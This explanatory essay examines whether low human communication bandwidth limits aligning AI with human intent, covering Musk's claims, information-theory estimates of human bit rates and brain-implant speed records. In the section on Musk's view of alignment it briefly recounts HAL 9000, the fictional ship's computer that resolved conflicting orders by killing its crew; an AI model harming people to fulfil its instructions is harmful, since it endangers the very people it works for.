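# Is communication bandwidth the bottleneck in conveying human intent to AI?

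## What does it mean to say that bandwidth is the bottleneck?

People give instructions to artificial intelligence (AI) systems mostly by typing and speaking, which are much slower than the exchange of data between computers. Bandwidth is the amount of information a channel can carry per second. Elon Musk, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink, has argued for about a decade that the low bandwidth between people and machines is itself a danger. He thinks increasing it would help with alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want.

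Typing is slow, but people disagree about whether this explains many of the cases in which an AI does something its user didn't want. The user may not have made up her mind, or may have left out a condition that seemed too obvious to mention. The AI may also have understood her and done something else. A faster channel would help with only some of these failures.

### Musk's claim and its history

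*Human–AI symbiosis*, a page on the fan-made wiki Muskwiki, traces the idea to a 2016 conversation with the start-up investor Y Combinator, in which Musk said that "we're currently bandwidth limited" and linked a faster connection to the brain with AI safety. His best-known statement of it came in September 2018, on Joe Rogan's podcast. According to the transcript by Singju Post, Musk said that the purpose of Neuralink was a high-bandwidth link to the brain, "because we have a bandwidth problem". He said that a phone is already an extension of its owner, but that only a "tiny straw" of information runs between the two. He thought that output had even got worse, because people who once typed with ten fingers now type with their thumbs.

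In 2018, Elon Musk told Joe Rogan that people would not control advanced AI, and that the best outcome given that was to merge with it. He was not really worried about AI misunderstanding instructions. AI would become a third layer of the mind, on top of the limbic system (roughly, the older brain structures behind drives and emotions) and the cortex, which does the planning. He thought that with enough bandwidth between the cortex and this new layer, the AI would not "de facto separate" from the person, and the future would reflect the summed wishes of billions of people. In an interview reported in Axios' *Elon Musk*, he also gave a political reason, which was to keep governments and large corporations from monopolising digital intelligence.

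By August 2024, Elon Musk had made the link to alignment explicit. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, he recalled asking himself years earlier what would stand in the way of aligning "collective human will" with AI, and concluding that it was people's slow rate of output. He thought technology might raise that rate by three orders of magnitude, maybe six, but said he would not call the idea a panacea or a sure thing.

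The most recent and most sweeping statement comes from a new interview with Musk. The finance channel of the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV carried remarks from it on 23 September 2026, and *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026), in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻, summarised them that evening. Musk argued that even a friendly AI, willing to serve people, would face a channel that is too slow, so any technology that speeds up human communication would improve the alignment between people and machines. Without such technology, he said, dealing with a person would be much like talking to a tree for an AI that communicates at a trillion bits per second. He had used the same comparison with Fridman two years earlier.

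Musk's figures for human bandwidth vary widely. He told Fridman that a person averages "less than one bit per second over the course of a day". In the CCTV remarks he put the human peak at about 100 bits per second, and in CEOInterviews' *Elon Musk on AI infrastructure* he said "a few hundred". These numbers need not conflict, because a peak and a daily average are different quantities, but he reached the daily average by treating tokens as bits. He reasoned that a day has 86,400 seconds and that nobody produces 86,400 tokens in a day. A token is a chunk of text, often a short word or part of one, and it can carry several bits. To use invented numbers, someone who produced 20,000 tokens in a day at ten bits each would average about 2.3 bits per second. That is still slow, as is the much-discussed estimate of 10 bits per second for deliberate human behaviour. The daily average also includes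 the hours when a person is asleep or has nothing to ask for, so it is a poor guide to how fast she can instruct a machine when she wants to.

Musk also doesn't treat bandwidth as the whole of alignment. In October 2026 the biographer Walter Isaacson asked him which principle would matter most if he were in charge of alignment. In the Chinese rendering of the conversation published in 虎嗅网's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), he answered that it was the pursuit of truth, together with a deep curiosity about the universe. He gave the example of HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which had orders to bring the crew to their destination and to hide the purpose of the mission from them. HAL reconciled the two orders by killing the crew. It had received both orders in full and understood them, so a faster channel between HAL and its makers would have helped only if they had used it to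 notice and remove the contradiction.

### Two arguments under one name

Musk's remarks run together two arguments that need different evidence.

On one reading, the problem is content: an instruction carries too few bits to specify what the person wants, so the AI has to guess the rest. Musk makes this point when he applies the tree comparison to alignment. He told Fridman that somebody might sincerely want to make a plant happy, but the plant is "not saying a lot". He made the same complaint about phones, and thinks their biggest problem is working out what their owners want from so few keystrokes.

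The other is about pace. The instructions may be clear, but the AI does so much between one human message and the next that the person drops out of the process. Musk pointed out to Fridman that a computer could run a trillion instructions while its user hesitates for a second. He also suggested that even a benign AI would get bored waiting for people to finish their sentences.

The difference matters because a slow channel can deliver any finite message if both sides wait long enough. If a task needs 500 bits of instruction and a person manages 10 bits per second, the transfer takes only 50 seconds. The argument from content must therefore also assume either that the necessary message is enormous or that people won't take the trouble to send it. The argument from pace instead assumes that the AI will not or cannot wait. This second argument gets stronger as machines get faster, even if every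 instruction arrives intact, so it describes a problem of control as much as of communication.

### Bits, entropy and channel capacity

The units come from information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948. A bit is the information gained from learning which of two equally likely possibilities holds. Suppose an assistant has to find out which of four equally likely dishes a colleague wants for lunch. Two yes-or-no questions are enough, because each can halve the remaining options, so the order carries 2 bits of information.

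Now suppose the assistant has watched this colleague for months. She takes soup on half of all days, salad on a quarter, and curry or pasta on an eighth each. The sensible first question is whether she wants soup, and half the time the matter ends there. Entropy is the average number of bits needed to identify an outcome, given how likely each outcome is. For outcomes with probabilities *p*, the formula is

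H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

which here comes to ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits. If she were a real creature of habit and ordered soup 97 percent of the time, with 1 percent for each of the others, the entropy would drop to about a quarter of a bit. The menu is the same in all three cases. What changed is the assistant's prior, meaning the probabilities a listener assigns to possible meanings before hearing the message. A listener with a good prior needs fewer bits.

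Channel capacity is the highest rate at which a channel can carry information while keeping errors arbitrarily rare. If the colleague answers by pressing one of two buttons once a second, and the buttons always work, the capacity is 1 bit per second. If each press has an 11 percent chance of registering as the wrong button, the capacity falls to about half a bit per second, because she needs extra presses to make sure the right order gets through.

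If a cable carrying a trillion bits per second replaced the buttons, the colleague's order would arrive about two seconds sooner, but it would still contain at most 2 bits, and lunch would be no better. The cable also wouldn't help if she hadn't decided what she wanted. The case for bandwidth seems stronger when she wants something the menu can't express, such as curry without peanuts, and only if it comes before one o'clock. With two buttons, she might not bother to spell that out, and then her order would leave out part of what she wanted because the channel was slow.

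Interface capacity and expressed rate are easy to confuse. A device's interface capacity is the number of bits per second it can record or carry, whether or not the user meant any of them. A person's expressed rate is the number of bits per second her deliberate output conveys about what she means or chooses. A video camera pointed at someone's face has a huge interface capacity, but that person's expressed rate may be close to zero. When Musk compares a person's bits per second with a computer's terabits, he is comparing something like an expressed rate with an interface capacity.

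Musk seems aware that the raw data rate isn't all that matters. He told Fridman that a large vocabulary raises a speaker's "effective bit rate", and that a meme works as data compression because the listener already has the template in his head. In the terms above, this is a point about priors, which let people convey more without a faster channel. He also conceded that having to compress may be good for people because it makes them work out what is essential. He expected communication to become "far more verbose" at a higher data rate, much as programs grew once memory was cheap. If he is right, padding would use up some of any gain in bandwidth.

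### From a wish to an AI's behaviour

Transmission is only one of several steps between a person wanting something and a machine doing it. Suppose a woman asks an AI agent to book a restaurant for her father's birthday.

1. She forms a wish. She wants somewhere nice, though she may not have asked herself whether a quiet room matters more to her than good food.
2. She expresses it, which means choosing words and leaving things out. Her father can't manage stairs, and it doesn't occur to her to say so.
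3. She transmits the words, by keyboard or by voice.
4. The AI infers her intent, that is, what she wants it to do in this case, including the conditions she has not stated. It combines her words with its prior about birthdays, fathers and restaurants.
5. The AI acts on what it has inferred, and makes a booking.

Then she checks the result, and if it's wrong she goes back to one of the earlier steps. If the AI books a table at the top of a steep staircase, almost any of those steps could have caused the mistake, and she can't tell which from the booking alone. She may never have thought about access, or she may have thought of it and not said it. The AI may have misread the information it had, or read it correctly and booked the place anyway because the ground floor was full.

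Musk's description of conversation covers the middle of this path. A speaker models the listener's mind, compresses a concept into a few syllables, says them, and hopes the listener will unpack them into something close to the original. He called this process very lossy, but the loss he describes happens in expressing and inferring, and a faster keyboard speeds up only transmission. A brain–computer interface (BCI), which turns recorded brain activity into text, speech or control signals, could do more if it picked up the concept before the speaker compressed it into words. Much of the appeal of Musk's proposal depends on that possibility, which a device that only let people type quickly by thought would not deliver.

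### A test for bottlenecks

A bottleneck is the stage of a process whose improvement would most improve the final result. One way to find it is to speed up each stage in turn, holding the others fixed, and compare how much the result improves.

Suppose a person spends 6 minutes deciding what to ask an AI for, 1 minute typing the request and 3 minutes checking the answer, and the AI's own work takes no noticeable time. An infinitely fast channel would eliminate the minute of typing and save 10 percent of the total time. A channel ten times faster than typing would already save 9 percent, so any further increase in speed could save at most another 6 seconds. Halving the time spent deciding would save 30 percent.

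If a stage takes a fraction *f* of the total time, and someone makes it *s* times faster, the fraction of time saved is *f* × (1 − 1/*s*), which can never exceed *f*. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. By this rule, bandwidth can also be the bottleneck. For a paralysed person who spells out words letter by letter, the same task might take 6 minutes of deciding, 40 of spelling and 3 of checking, so a perfect channel would save about 82 percent of the time. Whether bandwidth is the bottleneck therefore depends on who is communicating and what they are trying to do.

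For alignment, though, saving time is less interesting than avoiding mistakes. Suppose 20 of every 100 requests end badly, 4 because the user cut the message short to save typing and 16 because she had not thought the matter through or the AI misjudged what she said. By itself, a perfect channel could prevent at most 4 of these failures.

That may understate the value of a faster channel, because even if it saves little time, it can make room for more rounds of correction. Suppose the user in the 10-minute example has 18 minutes in all. She spends 6 minutes deciding, which leaves 12. Each round takes 1 minute of typing and 3 of checking, so she gets three rounds. With instant transmission, a round takes 3 minutes and she gets four. If every round halves the remaining errors, she ends with a sixteenth of the original errors instead of an eighth. The benefit depends on her being able to spot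 what is wrong in each draft and on the AI acting on her corrections.

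## How many bits per second can a person express?

The figure of 10 bits per second for deliberate behaviour comes from *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), by Zheng and Meister, two neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology. The paper collects about seventy years of measurements of human performance, from laboratory reaction tests to video-game records, and converts them all into bits per second. In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Zheng recalls that she wasn't convinced by the first few estimates, but was once she kept finding the same small number in almost every behaviour she looked at.

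Their main example is a typist copying a handwritten manuscript. An advanced typist manages 120 words a minute, or 2 words a second. At 5 characters a word, that makes 10 keystrokes a second. If she had 32 keys and all were equally likely, each press would carry 5 bits, and she would produce 50 bits per second. But English is very predictable, and someone who has read "see you tomorrow mor" hardly needs the rest of the word. Given the text before it, a character of English carries only about 1 bit, an estimate that goes back to Shannon's work in 1951. So the sum is

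2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

Typists rely on this predictability themselves, and slow down sharply when they have to copy random characters.

The figure of 1 bit per character is rounded. *Information Theory and Language*, a 2020 research overview, describes an experiment in which 683 people made more than 100,000 guesses at the next character of English texts. Their guesses implied about 1.4 bits per character, or 1.22 when only the best guessers were counted. Estimates from language models of the time were just above 1. The same typing therefore carries between 10 and 14 bits per second, depending on who or what predicts the text.

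Most people are much slower than the typist in the example. Dhakal and colleagues analysed 136 million keystrokes in 2018 and found an average of about 51 words a minute, or a little over 4 bits per second. Like the typist, their volunteers were copying sentences, and people who have to compose their own will usually be slower still.

### The other rates in the survey

| Activity | Bits per second | Calculation |
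|---|---|---|
| Typing English (expert) | 10 | 10 characters a second at 1 bit each |
| Listening to English narration | 13 | 160 words a minute, 5 characters a word, 1 bit each |
| Speech in 17 languages | 39 | bits per syllable × syllables per second |
| Reading English | 28–45 | 7–9 letters per glance of 200–250 milliseconds, 1 bit each |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds |
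| Memorising a shuffled deck of cards | 17.7 | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds |
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 | 1,467 digits in 5 minutes |
| Playing StarCraft (professional) | 10 | keystrokes at no more than 1 bit each |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 | about 20 bits in half a second |

The calculations for the cube and the cards are based on counting possibilities. A Rubik's cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible positions, so a person who knows exactly which one he is looking at has taken in 65 bits. A record-holder looked at the cube for about 5.5 seconds and then solved it blindfolded, which shows that he had the information. A deck of 52 cards has about 2²²⁶ possible orders. The champion who memorised one in 12.74 seconds had to wait until five minutes after first seeing the deck to recite it.

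Zheng and Meister estimated the rate of object recognition from a 1956 experiment in which people saw 16 line drawings for half a second. Everyone named at least one object, and most named two. If each drawing shows one of about 1,000 common things, naming it takes about 10 bits, so naming two in half a second is a rate of 40 bits per second.

Some of the other estimates are less exact. Zheng and Meister list StarCraft at 10 bits per second, but the peak rate they work from, 1,000 actions a minute at 1 bit each, gives 16.7. They give 7 for Tetris, although they describe a piece with 36 possible placements and players who place three or four pieces a second, which would allow more than 15. They say that many of the numbers are rough, and probably correct to within a factor of 2. That is accurate enough for comparing people with computers, but not for determining whether speech is faster than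 typing.

Several of these rates, such as those for reading a page or memorising a deck, also measure intake rather than expression. They still bear on Musk's claim that slow fingers hold back a fast mind, because if he were right, people should do far better at tasks that don't need their fingers.

### Why speech comes out at 13 or at 39

The estimate of 13 bits per second for English narration uses the same calculation as the typing estimate, but with speaking speed. A comfortable pace for a narrated presentation is 160 words per minute. At 5 characters per word and 1 bit per character, that is 13.3 bits per second.

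The figure of 39 bits per second comes from a 2019 study by Christophe Coupé and colleagues. The researchers estimated how many bits a syllable carries in each of 17 languages, according to *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, a press release from CNRS, the French national research centre. The estimates ranged from 5 bits, which is like picking one of 32 equally likely syllables, to 8 bits, or one of 256. Speakers of languages with more informative syllables say fewer of them per second, so the information rate is nearly the same across languages. Speech averages about 6 syllables a second across languages, according to *Professional or Amateur?*, a paper on the working memory behind speech. At that pace, 39 bits per second is about 6.5 bits per syllable.

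The two estimates differ mostly in how much context the listener can use. Coupé and colleagues measured how hard a syllable is to predict from the one before it, while Shannon's guessers could use everything they had read so far. In "Our first plane was late, so we missed our connecting flight", a listener who has followed the sentence can predict "flight", so the word carries almost no information for her. If she remembered only the syllable "-ting", she would have to consider hundreds of possibilities. Zheng and Meister note that the estimate of 39 bits per second ignores much of the redundancy in language, and that the true rate must be lower.

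Pace also accounts for some of the gap. At about one and a half syllables per English word, the narrator says only 4 syllables a second, while the cross-language average is 6, a factor of 1.5. The remaining factor of 2 comes from context, since the narrator's syllables carry about 3.3 bits each instead of 6.5.

The rate therefore depends on both the speaker and the listener. A good language model uses far more context than one syllable, so the lower estimate is the better guide to what people convey to an AI. The AI doesn't miss anything as a result, because it could already have filled in much of what the extra bits would have added.

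### Does the average person produce less than one bit per second?

A better calculation than Musk's own supports his estimate that a person expresses less than one bit per second, averaged over a whole day. In 2007, Matthias Mehl and colleagues had nearly 400 students wear recorders that sampled their conversations, and estimated that the students spoke about 16,000 words a day. At 5 characters a word and 1 bit a character, that is 80,000 bits a day, or 0.93 bits per second.

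A 2025 re-analysis by Tidwell, Mehl and colleagues pooled recordings of about 2,200 people and found fewer words, a little over 13,000 a day for women and just under 12,000 for men. This lowers the average to between 0.7 and 0.8 bits per second. A student from the 2007 sample who also typed 2,000 words a day would average just above 1. At 6.5 bits per syllable, the figure from the cross-language study, the 16,000 words come to about 1.8 bits per second. Musk is roughly right if the listener makes good use of context.

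But his number measures how much people use the channel, and is a poor guide to its capacity. Speaking 16,000 words at the narrator's pace takes 100 minutes, and the channel is silent for the other 22 hours and 20 minutes of the day. If the speaker talked around the clock, her average would rise fourteenfold without any new technology. Zheng and Meister make a similar point about their typist, who would convey almost no information if the manuscript repeated a single letter forever. They think people reach their capacity only in special circumstances, such as professional typing or a competitive match.

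A channel that is idle most of the day isn't saturated, so widening it wouldn't automatically make it carry more. Musk could reply that people stay silent partly because speaking and typing are laborious. For example, someone may accept a mediocre answer from an AI because explaining what was wrong with it would take two minutes. We can't tell from daily word counts how often this happens, because the counts could be the same if everyone had said all they wanted to.

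### What the 10 bits leave out

Counting bits requires a decision about which differences matter. If a typist holds a key down for 91 milliseconds instead of 92, she has strictly speaking done something different, and finer instruments would find more such differences without end. Zheng and Meister get around this by fixing a task. In their formula

I = H(A) − H(A|C)

H(A) is the entropy of a person's actions. H(A|C) is the entropy that remains once the context C is known, including the task and what the person has done so far. That remainder counts as noise here. For a typist who makes no mistakes, H(A|C) is zero because the manuscript determines every keystroke.

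This rate leaves out much of what the body does. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) gives the example of turning one face of a Rubik's cube. The fingers have to find their places and keep their grip, and the hand corrects itself by touch, but the rate counts only the choice of which face to turn. *Let Us Dance Just a Little Bit More* (2011) reports much higher rates, from 640 to 1,653 bits per second, when the movement itself is counted. The experiment recorded people performing the same movement pattern twice, then treated the detail the two performances shared as controlled and the differences as noise. Pairs of unrelated movements gave values around zero or below, as they should if the method works.

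People can control their bodies at more than a thousand bits per second, but they aren't making a thousand bits' worth of choices each second. Someone performing a practised sequence chooses the sequence as a whole, and an onlooker who knows it learns little from watching it again. To communicate at that rate, a dancer would have to invent movements that the audience couldn't predict and mean something by each one.

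Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, raised a related objection in The New York Times (2024), arguing that the bit rate would be vastly higher if it included the unconscious signals that keep people upright and walking. He and Andrew Pruszynski then published a reply in *Nature Neuroscience*, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025). Their point about the brain seems right, and Zheng and Meister also describe an "outer brain" that handles fast streams of sensory and motor signals. But Sauerbrei agrees with Zheng and Meister about conscious tasks, and called that part of their case "airtight" (Case Western Reserve University, *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study*, 2025).

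Only conscious tasks matter for instructing an AI. A sensor on the leg muscles wouldn't reveal which restaurant its wearer wanted. Tone of voice and gesture do carry meaning, and neither estimate for speech includes them. A sarcastic tone can reverse the meaning of a sentence, but telling a listener which of two readings is right takes at most one bit, so signals like this probably don't add much to the rate.

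It's also doubtful that 10 bits per second is one fixed speed limit. Lam and Zénon (2021), in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, studied people following a target with their movements. They separated the predictable part of the response from the error-correcting part, and found that the information rate of the error-correcting part rose as the task got harder. Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016), in *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, varied how uncertain a stimulus was and how briefly people saw it. They estimated the capacity of cognitive control, the process that selects what to attend to, at only 3 to 4 bits per second. These studies measure slightly different things and their results differ by more than a factor of 2, but none of them puts deliberate choice near the rates of a computer.

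### The "Musk illusion"

Many people feel that far more goes on in their heads than they can say. Zheng and Meister call this feeling the Musk illusion and compare it with eyesight. People have the impression of a sharp, colourful scene all around them because they find detail wherever they look, although the eye sees fine detail only near the centre of its gaze. Zheng and Meister think the same happens with thought. In the next second a person could have any one of about a thousand thoughts (2¹⁰, or 10 bits' worth), so they all seem to be there at once, but she can only have them one at a time. Zheng and Meister therefore predict that with an implant, Musk would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and that a telephone would work just as well.

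Part of this argument rests on measurements. Deliberate output is slow in every task surveyed. Psychologists have also found that people facing two tasks at once delay the second, and that even chess grandmasters consider candidate moves one at a time. Vision is also well known to lose detail towards the edge of the visual field.

Less experimental evidence supports the claim that the body isn't what slows people down. Blindfolded cube solvers spend about as long looking at the cube beforehand as turning it, and Zheng and Meister would expect a different balance if the hands were the obstacle. Meister told The Transmitter that fingers and larynx "are not a tight bottleneck". However, memory contests and cube solving measure what a person can absorb, retain and later reproduce, which may be less than what passed through her mind. In the survey's own figures, people also read English about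 three to four times as fast as an expert types it, so the hands may well slow people down by a factor of a few.

Zheng and Meister infer from the analogy with vision that a rich inner life is an illusion. They also offer a thought experiment about pure thinking, based on Twenty Questions. If a good guesser can usually identify what a player has in mind with 20 yes-or-no questions, the player's choice contained about 20 bits of information, and it took a few seconds to make. But this measures only the thought the player settled on, not others she may have considered and rejected.

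The prediction about the implant is also an inference. Jiang too is sceptical of enormous gains, but points out that all existing estimates come from people using a natural body and an ordinary means of output. Jiang says it "remains an empirical question" whether a faster stream of plans or meanings exists behind that output, and how fast it runs. A device that read this stream would also pick up words the person had considered and dropped, which would add to her expressed rate only if she confirmed she meant them.

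The question is hard to settle because nobody knows where the limit comes from. The light-sensitive cone cells of one eye can pass on about 1.6 billion bits per second, while a single neuron in the cortex transmits about 10, as much as the whole person. Zheng and Meister considered the usual explanations, such as noisy neurons or a shortage of neural resources, and found none that accounts for so large a gap. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist whom they thank in their paper, told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the limit, and added that we don't really know why. An implant might leave the limit where it is, or it might raise it if part of the limit lies in the route from brain to hand.

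Switching from average typing to speaking at a narrator's pace roughly triples a person's rate, and anyone with a microphone can do that today. Musk hopes for a thousandfold increase or more. A thousand times the narrator's pace is 160,000 words a minute, or about two novels. An implant could help someone reach that rate only if they were already thinking that fast.

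## How fast are brain–computer interfaces, and could they outpace speech?

No implant has let a person communicate as fast as most people talk. The fastest implants turn attempted speech into text at 75 to 78 words a minute, about half the pace of a narrator. This is still a large improvement for someone who has lost the ability to speak, and the devices are getting better. Whether they could ever overtake speech depends on what they read from the brain.

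### From neurons to a cursor or a word

Neurons in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that directs movement, produce brief electrical pulses when a person tries to move, even if paralysis keeps the signal from reaching the muscles. An implant's electrodes pick up these pulses, and a program called a decoder turns them into commands for a computer.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, one neuron fires 20 times a second at rest, 30 times when the user tries to move her hand to the right and 10 times when she tries to move it to the left. A second neuron does the same for up and down. If the first is firing at 30 and the second at 20, the decoder moves the cursor to the right. Real decoders combine many noisy signals and have to learn how each one relates to movement. During calibration, the user tries to follow a target on the screen, so the program can match the activity it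 records with the movement she is attempting at each moment.

The match doesn't last, because the signals drift. *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (Łysoń, 2026) reports that participants in Neuralink's trials spent about 55 minutes a week recalibrating. The company then trained models on more than 50,000 hours of brain recordings to find patterns that stay stable as the signals change. For some participants, this cut calibration from ten minutes a day to about ten minutes a week.

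In speech decoding, the participant tries to say a sentence while electrodes record from the brain area that coordinates the lips, tongue and larynx. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) explain in *A cross-species neural foundation model for end-to-end speech decoding* that most systems first estimate the phonemes, the distinct sounds of the language, and then use a language model to assemble them into sentences. (They instead train a single network to do both.) If the signals don't distinguish "pear" from "bear", and the preceding words were "I'd like to eat a", the language model will output "pear".

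The language model predicts which words are likely, so the brain signals don't have to supply all the information in the sentence. But a decoder that relies on these predictions is more likely to get a surprising word wrong, so a user with an unusual request may have to repeat the part that matters most.

### The cursor record

Neuralink tests cursor control with a game in which the player clicks targets on a grid as fast as possible. Neuralink's *Play Webgrid* explains that the score depends on the grid size, the number of click types and the net number of correct targets per minute. With one type of click, the bit rate is

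B = log₂ *N* × (*C* − *W*) / *t*

where *N* is the number of squares, *C* the number of correct selections, *W* the number of wrong ones and *t* the time in seconds. The first factor is the number of bits per target, and the second is the number of net correct selections per second.

The public version of the game has a 35 × 35 grid, so correctly picking one of its 1,225 squares conveys log₂ 1,225, or about 10.3 bits. In October 2026 Neuralink reported that a participant known as P15 had reached 11.32 bits per second, beating the company's earlier record of 10.39. On a grid of this size, with one type of click, P15 would have needed 66 net correct selections a minute, for example 70 hits and 4 misses. If each target also required one of three types of click, each selection would convey another 1.6 bits, and 57 net selections a minute would be enough.

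Able-bodied people typically score 8 to 10 bits per second with a mouse, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). That equals 47 to 58 targets a minute on the same grid. Neuralink therefore says that P15 did better than most people without motor impairments. Antipov (2026), in *Рекорд мозга. Neuralink заявила*, points out that nobody has independently checked the record and that laboratories use different tasks and scoring methods. Neuralink's claim also compares a record-holder with ordinary mouse users. The best score at Neuralink was 17.1 bits per second, according to ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*. That equals 100 targets a minute.

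P15's score of 11.32 bits per second isn't directly comparable to the expert typist's 10, because Webgrid treats every square as equally likely, while the typist's figure counts 1 bit per character of English. By Webgrid's rule, the typist would score 50 bits per second, at 5 bits a key. If P15 used the cursor to write English on a 32-key on-screen keyboard and kept up 11.32 bits per second by Webgrid's rule, P15 would type 2.3 keys a second, or 27 words a minute. At 1 bit per character, P15's expressed rate would be only 2.3 bits per second.

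Progress has also been much slower than Musk predicted. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in August 2024, he expected implants to reach 100 bits per second, then 1,000, and perhaps a megabit per second within five years. Neuralink (2024) reported that its first participant, Noland Arbaugh, had reached 4.6 bits per second in his first research session and 8.0 later. The record has since risen by about 40 percent, and it would have to rise another 88,000-fold to reach a megabit per second by 2029.

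### Text and speech in the typist's unit

Implants that produce text are easier to compare with typing. Under the same assumptions used for the typist, their rate in bits per second is their words per minute divided by 12.

| Method | Words per minute | Bits per second | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined handwriting (BrainGate, 2021) | 18 | 1.5 | 5.9% of characters |
| Attempted touch-typing (BrainGate, 2026) | 22 | 1.8 | 1.6% |
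| Attempted speech (Stanford, 2023) | 62 | 5.2 | 23.8% of words |
| Attempted speech (UC San Francisco, 2023) | 78 | 6.5 | about 25% of words |
| Attempted speech at home (UC Davis, 2026) | 56 | 4.7 | 0.8% of words in prompted tests |
| Attempted speech (Neuralink, 2026) | 75 | 6.3 | 5.8% of words |
| *Average typist, by hand* | 51 | 4.3 | |
| *Narrator, by voice* | 160 | 13.3 | |

The figures for handwriting and touch-typing come from two Live in the Future pieces, *110 Characters Per Minute, 1.6% Errors* and a companion piece. The handwriting participant at BrainGate, an American research consortium, reached 90 characters a minute by imagining forming letters with a pen. Switching from letters to attempted speech in 2023 roughly tripled the rate. Speed has hardly changed since then, but accuracy has improved a great deal.

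Errors slow communication by more than their share of the words. When nearly a quarter of the words are wrong, as in the Stanford study, the reader doesn't know which ones, and the user has to take time to find and fix them. The table doesn't adjust speeds for this, so it understates how far the 2023 systems were behind the newer ones.

Neuralink's figures are the least certain of the recent ones. They come from one participant's first week with the implant. *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026), on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, notes that the company hasn't published a full paper or said what kind of task it used. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网 adds that 75 words a minute could be a peak or an average. The trial is to enrol about six people, mainly to test whether the device is safe.

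The best evidence for everyday use comes from the University of California, Davis. Casey Harrell has ALS, a disease that gradually destroys the nerve cells that control muscles, and his speech is very hard to understand. In 2023 a surgeon placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that coordinates speech. Harrell has since used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours and communicated over 183,000 sentences, according to UC Davis Health (2026). He averaged 56 words a minute, according to *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026), and works full time. The 99 percent accuracy comes from tests with prompted sentences. For ordinary use, the Executive Brief's *Casey Harrell’s ALS BCI decodes speech at 92% daily accuracy* gives 92 percent, which would mean about one wrong word in twelve. The study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026 and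 followed only Harrell.

Harrell produced close to 2 million words, which would take about 600 hours at 56 words a minute, so for more than 80 percent of the time he was using the system, he wasn't producing words with it. Healthy speakers are also silent for most of the day. But 2 million words over 19 months is only about 3,500 a day, roughly a quarter of what the students and other volunteers in the recording studies spoke. The slower channel may be part of the reason, which would support Musk's view that people say less when communicating is laborious. Harrell's illness, or days when he didn't use the device, could also explain the difference.

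Text on a screen also arrives late and without a tone of voice. In November 2026 the UC Davis researchers reported turning brain signals directly into a voice with a 10-millisecond delay, according to The Straits Times' *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (2026). A 58-year-old trained singer whom ALS had gradually silenced used the technique to sing a scale. A reanalysis raised the share of intelligible words to 94 percent, though experts said the technology still needs real-time tests. A short delay makes it easier to interrupt or take part in a quick exchange, even at the same words per minute.

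All these devices require brain surgery. Meta's Brain2Qwerty v2 instead uses magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the skull. Nine healthy volunteers spent ten hours each in the scanner and typed 22,000 sentences in total, according to The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants*. The system got 39 percent of the words wrong on average, and 22 percent wrong for the best participant. Because the volunteers were typing with their hands, their rate of about four sentences per minute of recording doesn't show that the system would let people write any faster.

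### 200 bits per second from a sheep

The American implant company Paradromics says in *Think Fast* that its Connexus implant transfers more than 200 bits per second, over 20 times the rate in Neuralink's first results. The company says this is also faster than human speech, which it estimates at about 40 bits per second.

The researchers played tones to sheep and used the implant's recordings to work out which tones the animals had heard. As a hypothetical example, a decoder that could reliably tell which of 32 equally likely sounds had just played would get 5 bits from each sound, or 200 bits per second at 40 sounds a second. In the experiment, all the information came from the researchers, who chose the sounds. The sheep's expressed rate was zero because they didn't choose or say anything.

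The 200 bits per second are therefore a useful measure of interface capacity. The benchmark also counts delay, which promotional videos can easily hide. The implant reached more than 200 bits per second with a total delay of 56 milliseconds, and Paradromics reports more than 100 bits per second with a delay of 11 milliseconds. But when Paradromics compares these rates with those of Neuralink's participants, it is comparing a device's capacity with people's performance using one.

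If the same capacity were available for attempted speech, it would be fifteen times the 13 bits per second a narrator needs. The electrodes would no longer be the bottleneck, and better hardware alone would do little for the speaker. This estimate may be too optimistic, since attempted speech could be harder to decode than a sound that arrives at a precisely known moment. Speech decoders used in people also still make mistakes that more or better electrodes might prevent.

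Paradromics has also argued both sides of the debate over human limits. In one post, it puts human movement at about 465 bits per second and says a pianist's brain must far exceed 10 bits per second. In another, it says a device with complete access to someone's thoughts could send everything that person wanted to do through a 100-bit-per-second modem from 1959 without losing anything. Both could be true if the first estimate measures details of movement and the second measures decisions.

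### From recorded signals to something the user means

Jiang separates three levels that the word "bandwidth" tends to merge. The first is interface capacity, which grows with the number and quality of electrodes. The second is the set of neural states a decoder can tell apart. The third is what the user recognises and confirms as her own expression. An increase at one level can help the next, but not necessarily in proportion.

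A brain implant could pick up more information than a person's choice contains. Suppose a woman is deciding between a Thai and an Italian restaurant, and both options are active in her brain. A good enough implant might detect both before she has chosen. If the AI books the first one it detects, it may book the restaurant she was about to reject.

According to Jiang, improvements to brain–computer interfaces should bring diminishing returns. Early gains are large because they come from bypassing damaged nerves, sparing the user physical effort and reducing decoding errors. After that, progress depends increasingly on how fast the user forms and confirms intentions, which extra electrodes don't change.

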